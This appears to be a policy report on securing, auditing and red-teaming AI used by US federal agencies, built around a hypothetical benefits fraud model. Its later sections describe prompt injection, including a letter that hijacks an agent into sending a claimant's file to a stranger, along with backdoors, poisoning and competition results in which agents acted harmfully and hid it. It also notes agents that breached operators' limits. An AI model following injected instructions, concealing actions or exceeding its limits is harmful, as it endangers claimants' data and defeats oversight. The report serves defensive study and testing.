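None of the three baselines includes SI-17, so an agency that doesn't add it could meet the security baseline with no fail-safe for its model. M-25-21 requires a fail-safe as part of human oversight, but only for high-impact AI and only where practicable.

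An agency that adopts SI-17 has to decide how it will detect a failure. A model that has begun to flag the wrong people still returns scores in the usual format at the usual speed, without the error message that a broken network connection would produce. The agency could set a trigger, such as a flag rate 50% above the monthly average, but that would catch only errors that change the total number of flags. It would not fire if the model missed more fraud and flagged more honest claimants in equal numbers.

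The agency also has to decide which state is safe. SI-17 requires agencies to write a procedure but gives no guidance on choosing between harms. If the fraud model stops, the agency can keep paying everyone and lose money to fraud, or hold all new claims and leave honest people without income. In a hospital, clinicians could go back to reading full records when a summarizing tool fails, provided the hospital still has enough staff.

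### Overlays for AI

NIST plans to adapt its existing security controls to AI rather than write a separate catalogue. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a series of overlays, which adjust the controls for a particular technology. The paper says that AI risks differ from those of traditional software "particularly around model integrity, training data security, and potential misuse", as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). NIST's reasons for reusing SP 800-53, given in its *COSAiS Use Cases*, are that AI security is closely tied to the security of the underlying computers and that many organizations already have staff and procedures for these controls.

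NIST proposed overlays for five use cases: generative AI such as a language model assistant, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. It plans an overview and methodology in Interagency Report (IR) 8605, followed by four volumes. IR 8605A covers predictive AI, 8605B generative AI, 8605C developers, and 8605D single and multiple agents. NIST says organizations are not required to use the overlays.

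So far only the volume on predictive AI has substantive content. The January outline covers two examples, a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and one that screens résumés. NIST starts from its own published list of attacks on AI and looks for controls that address each one. It notes which of these controls an agency should already have from the moderate baseline, then adapts the selection, including the baseline controls, to the use case. AC-6, for instance, addresses attempts to corrupt a model or its training data.

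NIST covers 11 controls and enhancements in detail and names another 48, including SI-10 and SI-17, only as candidates. Six of the 11, including analysing threats during development and preventing anyone from extracting the model through its outputs, are outside the moderate baseline, so an agency that adopted them would be doing more than it does now. But NIST does not change the wording of any of the 11 requirements. It suggests when to scan for vulnerabilities, including after significant changes to the model, and puts all its other guidance in the discussion, which explains a control but is not binding.

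One of those discussions shows how easily guidance for ordinary software can mislead when applied to AI. Under a control on unauthorized commands, NIST says that software should screen incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". Such screening makes sense for a predictive model, where the commands would target the surrounding software, but it would not stop a résumé stuffed with phrases that the model rewards, because that résumé contains no command. For a language model that reads résumés, the comparison with SQL injection fails for the same reasons as it does for letters. NIST would have to address prompt injection in the generative volume, but it has not published a draft of that volume.

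The outline also assumes that the AI system rates moderate and that the agency has already implemented the moderate baseline. That fits the benefits agency, but many high-stakes medical, infrastructure and public safety systems would rate high. Their operators could add the overlay to the high baseline, which includes nearly all the moderate controls and adds others, but they would get no advice on how those added controls apply to AI. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and said it would revisit it.

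The timetable has slipped at least twice. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it promised drafts of IR 8605 and 8605A by the third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, records a change of name on 20 October but lists no document newer than the January outline. No public draft appears to exist as of early December. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

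Threats have moved towards agents, but the overlays for agents come last in the planned order. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its list of attacks. The draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The overlays may have to change along with the list before the first overlay is finished.

### Other frameworks

Agencies and suppliers refer to several other documents when they describe their AI as secure. The documents differ a good deal in legal force.

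| Document | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 controls | Mandatory for federal systems outside national security | In use |
| FedRAMP | Sets security requirements for cloud services that agencies use | In use |
| Pentagon AI security framework | Required by the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Ordered in December 2025 |
| AI overlays | Optional | Outline of one volume |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Published in 2023, under revision |
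| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Voluntary | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| SAFE-AI | None | Published in April 2025 |

FedRAMP lets many agencies reuse one assessment of a cloud service. Each agency still has to authorize its own system, because the FedRAMP assessment cannot cover how that agency configures the service, which records it connects or who can log in. Departments reinforce this requirement in their own rules. For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *System and Information Integrity Standards* (2025) apply to contractors' systems and cloud services as well as the department's own systems.

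The Pentagon's framework will cover the security of AI that the department buys. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance, because it has often required suppliers to meet NIST standards.

The AI Risk Management Framework has a much wider scope than the separate Risk Management Framework that leads to an authorization, but agencies have much less obligation to follow it. It is NIST's broadest treatment of unfair or inaccurate AI, and it lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including security, validity, fairness, explainability and privacy (NIST, 2023). NIST gives "highly secure but unfair systems" as an example of an undesirable result. However, the framework is "intended for voluntary use", and NIST says that its suggested actions are not a checklist. NIST is also revising the text,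 and notes on its website that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes three focus areas: securing an organization's own AI systems (called "Secure"), using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The profile leaves bias and fairness to the AI Risk Management Framework, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*.

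SAFE-AI comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. It is not official policy, but it is the most practical of these documents for an assessor working now. Kressel and colleagues wrote it because NIST had not published guidance on securing AI systems, and they warn that assessors used to ordinary IT may miss threats specific to AI. They divide a system into its environment, platform, model and data, match the threats to each part with SP 800-53 controls, and supply interview questions and notes on the remaining risk.

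Kressel and colleagues also give a rule for sensitive data. If a locally run model does not change when it processes confidential records, processing them cannot cause it to leak them later. If the model does change, for example through further training on the records, they advise treating the model itself as sensitive, because someone might be able to extract the records by questioning it. The benefits agency would then have to guard copies of the model as carefully as the claims. SAFE-AI does not address fairness, explainability or reliability, which Kressel and colleagues consider outside the security of AI systems.

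### What an authorization proves

An authorization shows only that, on a certain date, assessors examined the controls an agency had chosen to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability against the threats it knew about, and an official accepted the remaining risk. It does not show that the system's outputs are correct, fair or lawful. Integrity controls can even preserve a discriminatory model, because they prevent unauthorized changes to it.

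Security and correctness are harder to separate in AI than in other software. NIST counts it as an attack when a fraudster learns to write claims that the model misses, even though the fraudster has gained no unauthorized access. In the January outline, NIST also wants agencies to consider whether a configuration change could introduce bias or reduce accuracy, and it expects them not to deploy models that fail their quality metrics. If agencies adopted this advice, they would learn more about a system's outputs from a security assessment than they do today. But each agency would define its own metrics, and a fraud model could meet a target for resisting known attacks without meeting any target for how it treats honest claimants.

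Some critics would call much of this paperwork. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes a large gap between recommendations for AI and what organizations do. Their research centre found 7,741 recommendations in 52 guidance documents, with many high-level objectives and few details on how to meet them. New documents can add to the volume without closing the gap. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, maps 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks in its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*. The crosswalk can help an assessor find the relevant control, but a control listed for prompt injection may not stop it. For example, an agency could fully document SI-10 for a language model by citing checks that an injected instruction would pass.

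The criticism is much weaker for controls that operate outside the model. Crichton and colleagues themselves note that AI models are software at their core, so many established practices still apply. An access limit enforced by a database holds whether the model is accurate, mistaken or under an attacker's influence. Likewise, if isolation leaves the model's computer with no route to the internet, the model cannot send files there, whatever instructions it receives.

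Recent failures of AI agents have strengthened this argument. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covers agents that take significant actions without instruction and breach their operators' limits. The agencies conclude that such incidents highlight the importance of traditional cybersecurity. Their ten voluntary practices include technical controls, shutting down undesired activity, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. Containment needs checking because isolation does not work if it is misconfigured. Existing guidance also has gaps on what to do once containment fails. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists an update to NIST's incident response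 guidelines as future work.

Containment achieves less when a system needs more power to do its job. The benefits agency's model flags 32,750 claims a year, or about 131 per working day. Suppose each flag suspends a payment, separate software caps suspensions at 150 a day, and staff review the total every five working days. If an attacker or a faulty update caused the model to flag everyone, it could suspend at most 750 payments before the review, out of a million claims. The agency can verify that limit without understanding the model. But on a normal day about 99 of the 131 flags are wrong, and the cap allows all of them. Lowering the cap to 50 would spare some honest claimants but let through most of the fraud the model detects.

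## What audit trails can prove

The benefits agency wrongly flags 24,750 honest claims a year. When one of those claimants disputes a decision, a reviewer has to find out what the model received, what it returned and what the investigator did next. An audit trail records those events. Without one, the reviewer has little to examine beyond the final letter, the case file and the staff's memories.

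### What a record has to hold

An ordinary log of who signed in and when is not enough to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision, and much of the other material needed is easy to lose. The lawyers Ramsden and Loring (2026) observe in *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* that a lot of what AI tools produce is designed to disappear or ends up somewhere the organization did not expect.

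Five controls in the audit family of NIST's catalogue matter most here. AU-2 requires an agency to choose which types of event it logs. AU-3 requires each entry to record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved. Under AU-6, staff review the entries for signs of unusual activity. AU-9 protects the log from unauthorized access, changes and deletion, and AU-11 requires the agency to keep it for a set period. All five are in the low, moderate and high baselines, so an agency can't avoid them by giving a system a low rating.

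| Item | What the agency should keep | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact text or field values the model received | AU-3 |
| Model version and settings | A precise version number, the randomness setting, the threshold for a flag | AU-3 |
| System prompt | The standing instructions in force at the time | AU-3 |
| Retrieved documents | Copies, or references to dated versions that will last as long as the log | AU-3, AU-11 |
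| Tool calls | Each request an agent made and the reply it got, in order | AU-2, AU-3 |
| Output | The text or score as the reviewer saw it, before any edits | AU-3, AU-9 |
| Reviewer's identity | A personal account, never a shared login | AU-3 |
| Time spent | When the reviewer opened and closed the file | AU-2, AU-6 |
| Action | Whether the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected the output, and the stated reason | AU-2, AU-6 |

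AU-9 (protection of audit information) and AU-11 (audit record retention) apply to every row, because an entry is useless if someone has altered or deleted it. AU-6 requires reviewing audit records for security purposes, but the same review could show that one investigator had cleared 60 flags in an hour.

AU-3 covers the reviewer's identity and action if the agency has chosen to log reviews, but its list does not mention prompts or model versions. An agency could therefore satisfy an assessor with a log showing that the model ran at 09:14 and finished without an error. NIST's January outline for predictive AI names AU-2 and AU-6 only as candidates for the overlay and does not advise agencies on which AI events to log. Commercial products don't necessarily log prompts and responses by default. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* instructs customers to turn this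 logging on.

### Hash chains

A log is weak evidence if its keeper can quietly rewrite it. A hash chain makes rewriting detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. If one character of the data changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

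h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Three entries from a fraud case might look like this:

| i | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, model version 3.2 scores the claim 0.91 | h(1) = H(h(0), record 1) |
| 2 | 09:20, investigator closes the file after 40 seconds | h(2) = H(h(1), record 2) |
| 3 | 09:21, investigator suspends payment | h(3) = H(h(2), record 3) |

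Suppose a manager later changes "40 seconds" to "4 minutes". Anyone who recomputes h(2) from the altered record gets a value that differs from the stored one. If the manager also replaces the stored h(2), the check fails at the third entry, because h(3) was computed from the old h(2). But the manager can recompute h(3) too, and then the whole chain passes the check.

An outsider can still catch the change if someone outside the manager's control, such as an inspector general, holds the original h(3). That copy also exposes a manager who deletes the last entry, which the log alone would not reveal because h(1) and h(2) still form a valid chain. How often the agency sends out the latest hash matters because, if it does so only at midnight, a manager can change that day's entries before then without leaving a trace.

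This provides a narrow guarantee that no one can alter an entry the outside copy covers without detection, provided the hash function is sound and the copy is safe. But AU-9 does not require a hash chain. The catalogue treats cryptographic protection of logs as an enhancement and includes it only in the high baseline, so the benefits agency, which is rated moderate, could do without it.

A chain also cannot show that the system recorded every event. If the software never logged a suspension, the hashes will still match. The agency can look for missing events by comparing the log with a separate system. If the payments system shows 131 suspensions on a day when the AI log shows 128, three are unaccounted for. A chain cannot show that a recorded reason was the real one either. An investigator who accepts a flag after 40 seconds can type "checked against bank records" without having checked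 them, and the chain will preserve that entry unchanged.

### Replaying a decision

Replaying a decision means running the same input through the same system and checking whether the output is the same. This is fairly easy for the fraud model. If the agency keeps the model file and the claim's field values, it should get the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Language models are harder to replay exactly because they usually choose each word, or piece of a word, at random from the likely candidates. Suppose a summary has 500 such pieces and each has a 99.9% chance of coming out as it did before. The chance that the whole summary matches is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Turning off the randomness makes a match more likely but doesn't always guarantee one. Servers handle requests in batches, the order of the arithmetic can vary with the load, and a tiny difference in the result can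 change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen. So a replay that differs from the logged output does not show that anyone altered the log. Running the system 100 times on the same input is more informative. If 30 of the summaries leave out the claimant's explanation, the appeal officer learns roughly how often the system makes that error.

If an agency logged only the product name and the supplier has since replaced the model, the agency can't tell which model wrote the summary. Even an exact version number is little help once the supplier has withdrawn that version.

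Databases change as well. If a caseworker corrects a claimant's income in March, a replay in June will use the corrected figure and may clear the claimant. The new output may be right, but it will not show what the investigator saw in January. The agency needs a copy of what the system retrieved at the time. For an AI agent, the agency also needs each tool's recorded replies, because running the tools again could send a second letter or make a second payment.

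If a replay of the fraud model returns 0.91 again, the agency has confirmed the logged score but still doesn't know which facts raised it. An analyst can alter one input, such as a recent change of address, and replay the case to see whether the score moves. Several explanation methods start this way. A log can also settle a dispute without a replay. If it shows that the retrieved documents belong to another person with the same name, the claimant should win the appeal even if nobody understands the model.

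### The National Archives memo

How long this material survives depends partly on whether it is a federal record. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, and they may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) has approved.

Under NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, an agency does not create a federal record merely by using an AI platform. Whether a prompt or an output is a record depends on whether people rely on it in a decision, use it for official business, circulate it or put it into an agency system. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) describes NARA's example of an employee who uses AI for early research on a white paper but neither shares the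 results nor includes them in the paper. Those results are unlikely to be records, even if the platform logged the searches.

By the same logic, an audit trail is likely to be a record if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. It is probably a personal file if an employee switches on the feature only as a personal reminder and nobody circulates the trail or uses it to make a decision. The agency has not necessarily "received" material that just sits on a supplier's platform.

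NARA bases its position on the statute, under which information becomes a record only if an agency preserves it, or ought to, as evidence of what the government did or because the information itself is valuable. Rough notes that nobody circulates or relies on have never met that test, and NARA sees no reason to treat an unused AI chat differently. It gives each agency "principal responsibility" for deciding what counts as a record and says there is no "one size fits all" solution (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). There is also a practical case for that approach, since the government's discounted AI deals alone had more than 3.4 million users in May.

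The memo is expressly limited to the Federal Records Act and sets no policy on AI governance, privacy, security, ethical use or the search for evidence in lawsuits. A prompt that is not a record under the Act may still be evidence that a court can demand, and other rules may require an agency to keep it.

Agencies may also destroy some AI material early even when it is a record. NARA's *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) defines transitory records as those needed only briefly, generally for less than 180 days, and allows agencies to destroy them when they have no further business use. Agencies may destroy intermediary records, which exist solely to create a later record, once the later record exists or business use ends, whichever comes later. NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) lists examples such as rough calculations, queries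 used to create a report, and drafts without significant changes. Neither category includes anything an agency needs as evidence of decision-making. According to the Energy Department's *GRS FAQ 5.2* (2023, since updated), the department replaced the flexible rule for intermediary records with a fixed one in August 2026, under which staff destroy electronic ones when they are 180 days old.

### An appeal seven months later

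Suppose that on 1 February a language model summarizes a claimant's file for the benefits agency and reports an undeclared second job. A caseworker paraphrases the finding in a refusal letter. The agency treats the summary as an intermediary record, because its purpose was to help produce the letter, and deletes it by 31 July under a 180-day rule like the Energy Department's. When the claimant's appeal is heard in September, the job turns out to belong to someone else.

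The appeal officer can still correct the result if the original documents survive. But the officer can't tell whether the model invented the job, the search retrieved the wrong person's file, or the caseworker misread an accurate summary. The agency therefore doesn't know what to fix, or whether other claimants lost benefits for the same reason.

On a fair reading, this agency has broken NARA's rules. The caseworker relied on the summary, which makes it evidence of decision-making, so neither category applies. The weakness is that someone has to recognize this before the deletion date, and often before any appeal. That person may be the caseworker whose decision the claimant will later challenge. An agency that has already found that its tool is not a principal basis for decisions may also be inclined to treat the tool's output as disposable, although NARA's test is only whether anyone relied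 on it.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their AI use. The U.S. Army (2025) similarly warned that staff could use AI to get around records rules "on a large scale". Some state and local governments have broader rules. King County, in Washington State, treats prompts and results as public records whenever the use relates to county business. In North Carolina, prompts and outputs are subject to retention schedules, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Under these rules, employees don't have to decide whether a chat counts as a record, though a retention schedule can still allow it to be destroyed early.

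An agency can keep a record and still withhold it from the public. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld over 100 documents about the use of AI to pick regulations to change or remove. The department claimed that AI prompts and "deliberative AI input" fell under a legal privilege for internal deliberations.

### What audits have found

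No government-wide audit appears to have measured how well agencies log AI decisions, but auditors have examined ordinary security logging, with poor results. After the SolarWinds breach, OMB's *M-21-31* (2021) set logging requirements and told agencies to reach the advanced level, tier 3, by August 2023. *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that only three of 23 civilian agencies had done so. Three were at tier 1 and the other 17 were at tier 0. Agencies at tier 0 could still keep logs, but they had not fully met the requirements for the most critical ones. Agencies blamed staff shortages and technical problems.

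GAO made one recommendation on logging to each of 19 agencies. All were still open in May 2026 because the agencies had not supplied enough evidence to close them, so it is unclear how much they had improved. On 22 May OMB withdrew the standard. Vought (2026) writes in the new memo, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14), that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that agencies had needed new and advanced tools to make sense of the data. GAO will now measure progress against the new memo, so future figures won't be directly comparable with those for 2023.

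The old memo required agencies to keep logs for 30 months, according to Splunk, which sells logging software. M-26-14 requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Even that minimum is uncertain, because the six-month figure appears at Level 4, which has no deadline. At Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, logs need to be searchable for only three months. Agencies do not have to hash their logs regularly until Level 3, and M-26-14 does not require them to chain the hashes or store them elsewhere.

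ExecutiveGov reports that agencies had to submit logging plans by 18 November. Counted from the same start date, the deadline to reach Level 1 is around 18 December 2026, and the deadline to reach Level 3 is in early July 2027.

An agency could meet all of these deadlines and still be unable to reconstruct a benefits decision. M-26-14 is about detecting and investigating attacks. It requires logs that show who did what on which system and what data they touched, but it doesn't require agencies to keep prompts, outputs or reviewers' reasons. The accompanying guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) comes closer to what a benefits decision needs. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* quotes its advice to keep the link between an original record and anything AI derives from it, with enough metadata to support "review, reproduction,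 and challenge". That advice would suit a benefits claim well, but CISA wrote it for AI that helps security teams analyse logs.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including those that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, to be designed to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates. The Act also requires suppliers and the organizations that use the AI to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027.

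Unlike the American approach, this does not make logging depend on whether an employee switched it on or later relied on the output. But Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for benefits systems, so a supplier could argue that its system need not log full prompts or retrieved documents. The six-month minimum is about as long as the Energy Department's 180 days, so the claimant with the September hearing would be no better off if an EU agency kept its logs only that long.

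### Privacy and cost

Storage is probably not the main cost of keeping records of decisions like these for longer. If a full text record of each claim takes 200 kilobytes, a million claims a year need 200 gigabytes, and seven years of records would fit on one hard drive. M-21-31 was expensive because it covered activity across whole networks. For AI decisions, agencies are likely to spend more on staff who can search the records, redact them and answer requests. Qflow's *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)* argues that this spending is justified because keeping too much costs money now, while a missing record may be discovered only years later, when nobody can recreate it. Qflow sells records software and has an interest in that conclusion, but it also suggests an inexpensive test, in which an agency picks an AI-assisted decision from the past 90 days, tries to rebuild it from the records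 it kept, and times the attempt.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit logging. A complete log creates a second copy of bank details and medical evidence that attackers could steal, and it lets managers track how long each employee spends on a file. An agency can reduce the duplication by keeping sensitive documents in the case file and logging only their hashes. Anyone with access to the file can then check that a document has not changed. The hash of something short and predictable, such as a nine-digit number, needs extra protection because a computer can try all one billion possibilities within minutes. Adding a long random value before hashing, and storing that value separately, prevents this.

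Hashes cannot replace documents, because a hash can only confirm a document that somebody still has. Data443, a security vendor, describes records as "recoverable from the hash chain" combined with logged policy decisions, but if the agency deletes a claimant's letter, the appeal officer can't recover it from the hash.

The benefits agency could also keep some records longer than others. It might keep full records of the 32,750 flagged claims until the appeal period ends, plus a random sample of the other 967,250 to check for missed fraud, and delete the rest sooner. The agency would then hold little extra data on most claimants, but an unflagged claimant outside the sample who later disputed how the agency handled their case would have no full record to rely on.

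## What adversarial testing can show

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail so that the agency can fix its weaknesses before a fraudster finds them. An audit trail, by contrast, helps the agency understand a failure that has already harmed someone. M-25-21 does not require adversarial testing by name.

### Kinds of attack

The list of attacks behind NIST's planned overlays comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary NIST guide. The guide sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge, and by whether they happen during training or use.

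Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Several state workforce agencies used ID.me, a face recognition service, to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the check, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors say a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

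Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data or tampers with the model itself. If a benefits agency retrains its fraud model on past claims, a fraud ring could poison the model by getting enough false claims labeled "honest" into the data. Poisoning can make the model worse overall, or it can create a backdoor, which leaves the model accurate until an input contains a particular trigger. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list real cases, including the millions of emails that attackers sent to mislead Gmail's spam filter.

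Privacy attacks extract information about people from a model or from published statistics. The US Census Bureau studied whether outsiders could reconstruct individual records from its published figures, and it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 results because of that risk. This method adds random noise and sets a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person.

Misuse means getting around the owner's restrictions on a generative model, for example by prompting an agency's public chatbot to write a convincing fake notice from that agency.

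Prompt injection can come directly from the user or indirectly from a third party whose document the model reads. In indirect injection, the user is often the victim. A caseworker might ask an agent to summarize the day's letters, and one letter might contain instructions that cause the agent to send another claimant's file to a stranger. Misuse and prompt injection overlap because misuse is a goal and prompt injection is one way to achieve it.

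### From threat model to report

A test starts with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can change and how much they know. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can only submit inputs and look at the results. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For the benefits agency's letter-answering agent, a sensible threat model might be a stranger who can send letters, cannot see the agent's instructions, and wants money or somebody else's file.

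The testers then write scenarios that each combine an ordinary task, such as answering a question about rent, with a harmful action the attacker wants, such as changing a bank account number. They also decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack. "The account number changed" is a better criterion than "the reply looked suspicious", because a program can check it and two testers will not disagree about it.

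Testers first run known attacks as a baseline, then design new ones for this system. They should develop the new attacks on some letters and measure them on others, since an attack tuned to one letter may fail on the next. They should also include crude attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 evasive samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without the mathematical optimization common in academic research.

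After repairs, the team tests again with new attacks and writes its report. A finding that 2% of attacks succeeded means little unless readers also know the model version, its settings, the tools available to the agent, the testers' skill, the number of attempts, the harmful actions that succeeded and the kinds of attack the team did not try.

### What each kind of access can miss

Agencies that rent a model often cannot inspect it. If an agency lacks access to the source code, model or data, Vought requires it to test in other ways, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the supplier evaluation data and obtaining the results.

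| Access | What testers can do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation data sent to the supplier | Measure errors on a fixed set of cases | Attacks that need several rounds of adjustment; differences between the supplier's set-up and the agency's |
| Queries to the service | Adjust each attack in light of the last response | Rare failures, hidden triggers and later changes to the model |
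| The model, its code and its training data | Search systematically for the worst inputs and look for poisoned data | Some hidden triggers; faults in the agency's own tools and permissions |

Sending test cases to the supplier is the weakest option for adversarial testing because the supplier sees them. It could then tune the model to them, even unintentionally, if they end up in later training data. The agency can reduce this risk by holding back some cases for a second round. The agency also has to trust that the supplier tested the same version, with the same instructions and filters, that staff will use.

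Querying the live service avoids most of those problems, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor. Suppose a poisoned model approves any claim that contains one particular 12-digit number. There are a trillion such numbers, so a million random queries would have a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. Even full access to the model may not reveal a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoned behaviour can survive later safety training, and that researchers have devised a type of backdoor that is in theory undetectable. They add that preventing insider threats throughout the supply chain will matter more if such backdoors prove practical.

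An attacker does not need full access either. In studies of black-box evasion, recent methods typically needed fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a model. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it and try the same attack on the real model. An agency that tests only through queries therefore has roughly the same access as many of its attackers, but probably less time.

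Any result also applies only to the system as it was during the test. M-25-21 tells agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", which includes an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. An agency can't follow that plan if its supplier changes the model without notice.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose an agency tests n cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting the chance at 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

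(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, or 1,000 cases in a million claims. When no test fails, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%. To lower the limit to one case in a million, the agency would need about three million clean tests.

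Tests are often less independent than they look. If the testers wrote 30 letters and produced 100 slight variations of each, they would have 3,000 results but perhaps only 30 independent ones. The limit would then be close to 10%.

The formula also holds only if the tests resemble live use, and an attacker can make live use differ from the tests. If a flaw affects one honest claim in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 claims would miss it about 97% of the time, and the agency might reasonably consider it too rare to matter. But a fraudster who discovers the flaw can write every claim to exploit it, and the system would fail on all of those claims.

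Repetition helps attackers too. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from failures, which improves their chances, but some attacks will never work on a given system, however often attackers repeat them.

### What government and competition tests have found

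*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much a test result can depend on the attacks chosen. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed, ran the evaluation using AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, messaging and banking. Each scenario gave an agent a legitimate task along with data that contained an attack. The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the models most resistant to such attacks at the time.

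The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then designed attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on the others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they were not designed for. An agency that ran only the standard attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of seven.

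CAISI also examined five harmful actions, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. It was lower because some attacks kept failing when repeated, so assuming independence overstates an attacker's chances against a target that resists consistently. CAISI also warns against relying on the average, because an action with a low success rate, such as stealing a large amount of data, can do far more damage than a harmless email.

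Public competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the security company Gray Swan AI and AISI, describes one that ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, across 22 models and 44 simulated settings. In one setting, participants tried to make an assistant disclose another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and participants produced every type of violation in every model. Counted by user session, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, which is a concern for agencies whose agents read documents from strangers.

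The organizers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One attempt was enough to make the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, and with ten attempts the figure was close to 100% for most models. An ordinary attacker would succeed less often, because the organizers had chosen attacks that had already worked, but anyone who obtained those attacks could reuse them.

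*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include CAISI and AISI staff, reports the most detailed results from 2026. They come from a competition in which the attacker controlled part of one document, such as an email or web page, and had to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the answer concealed it. The 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

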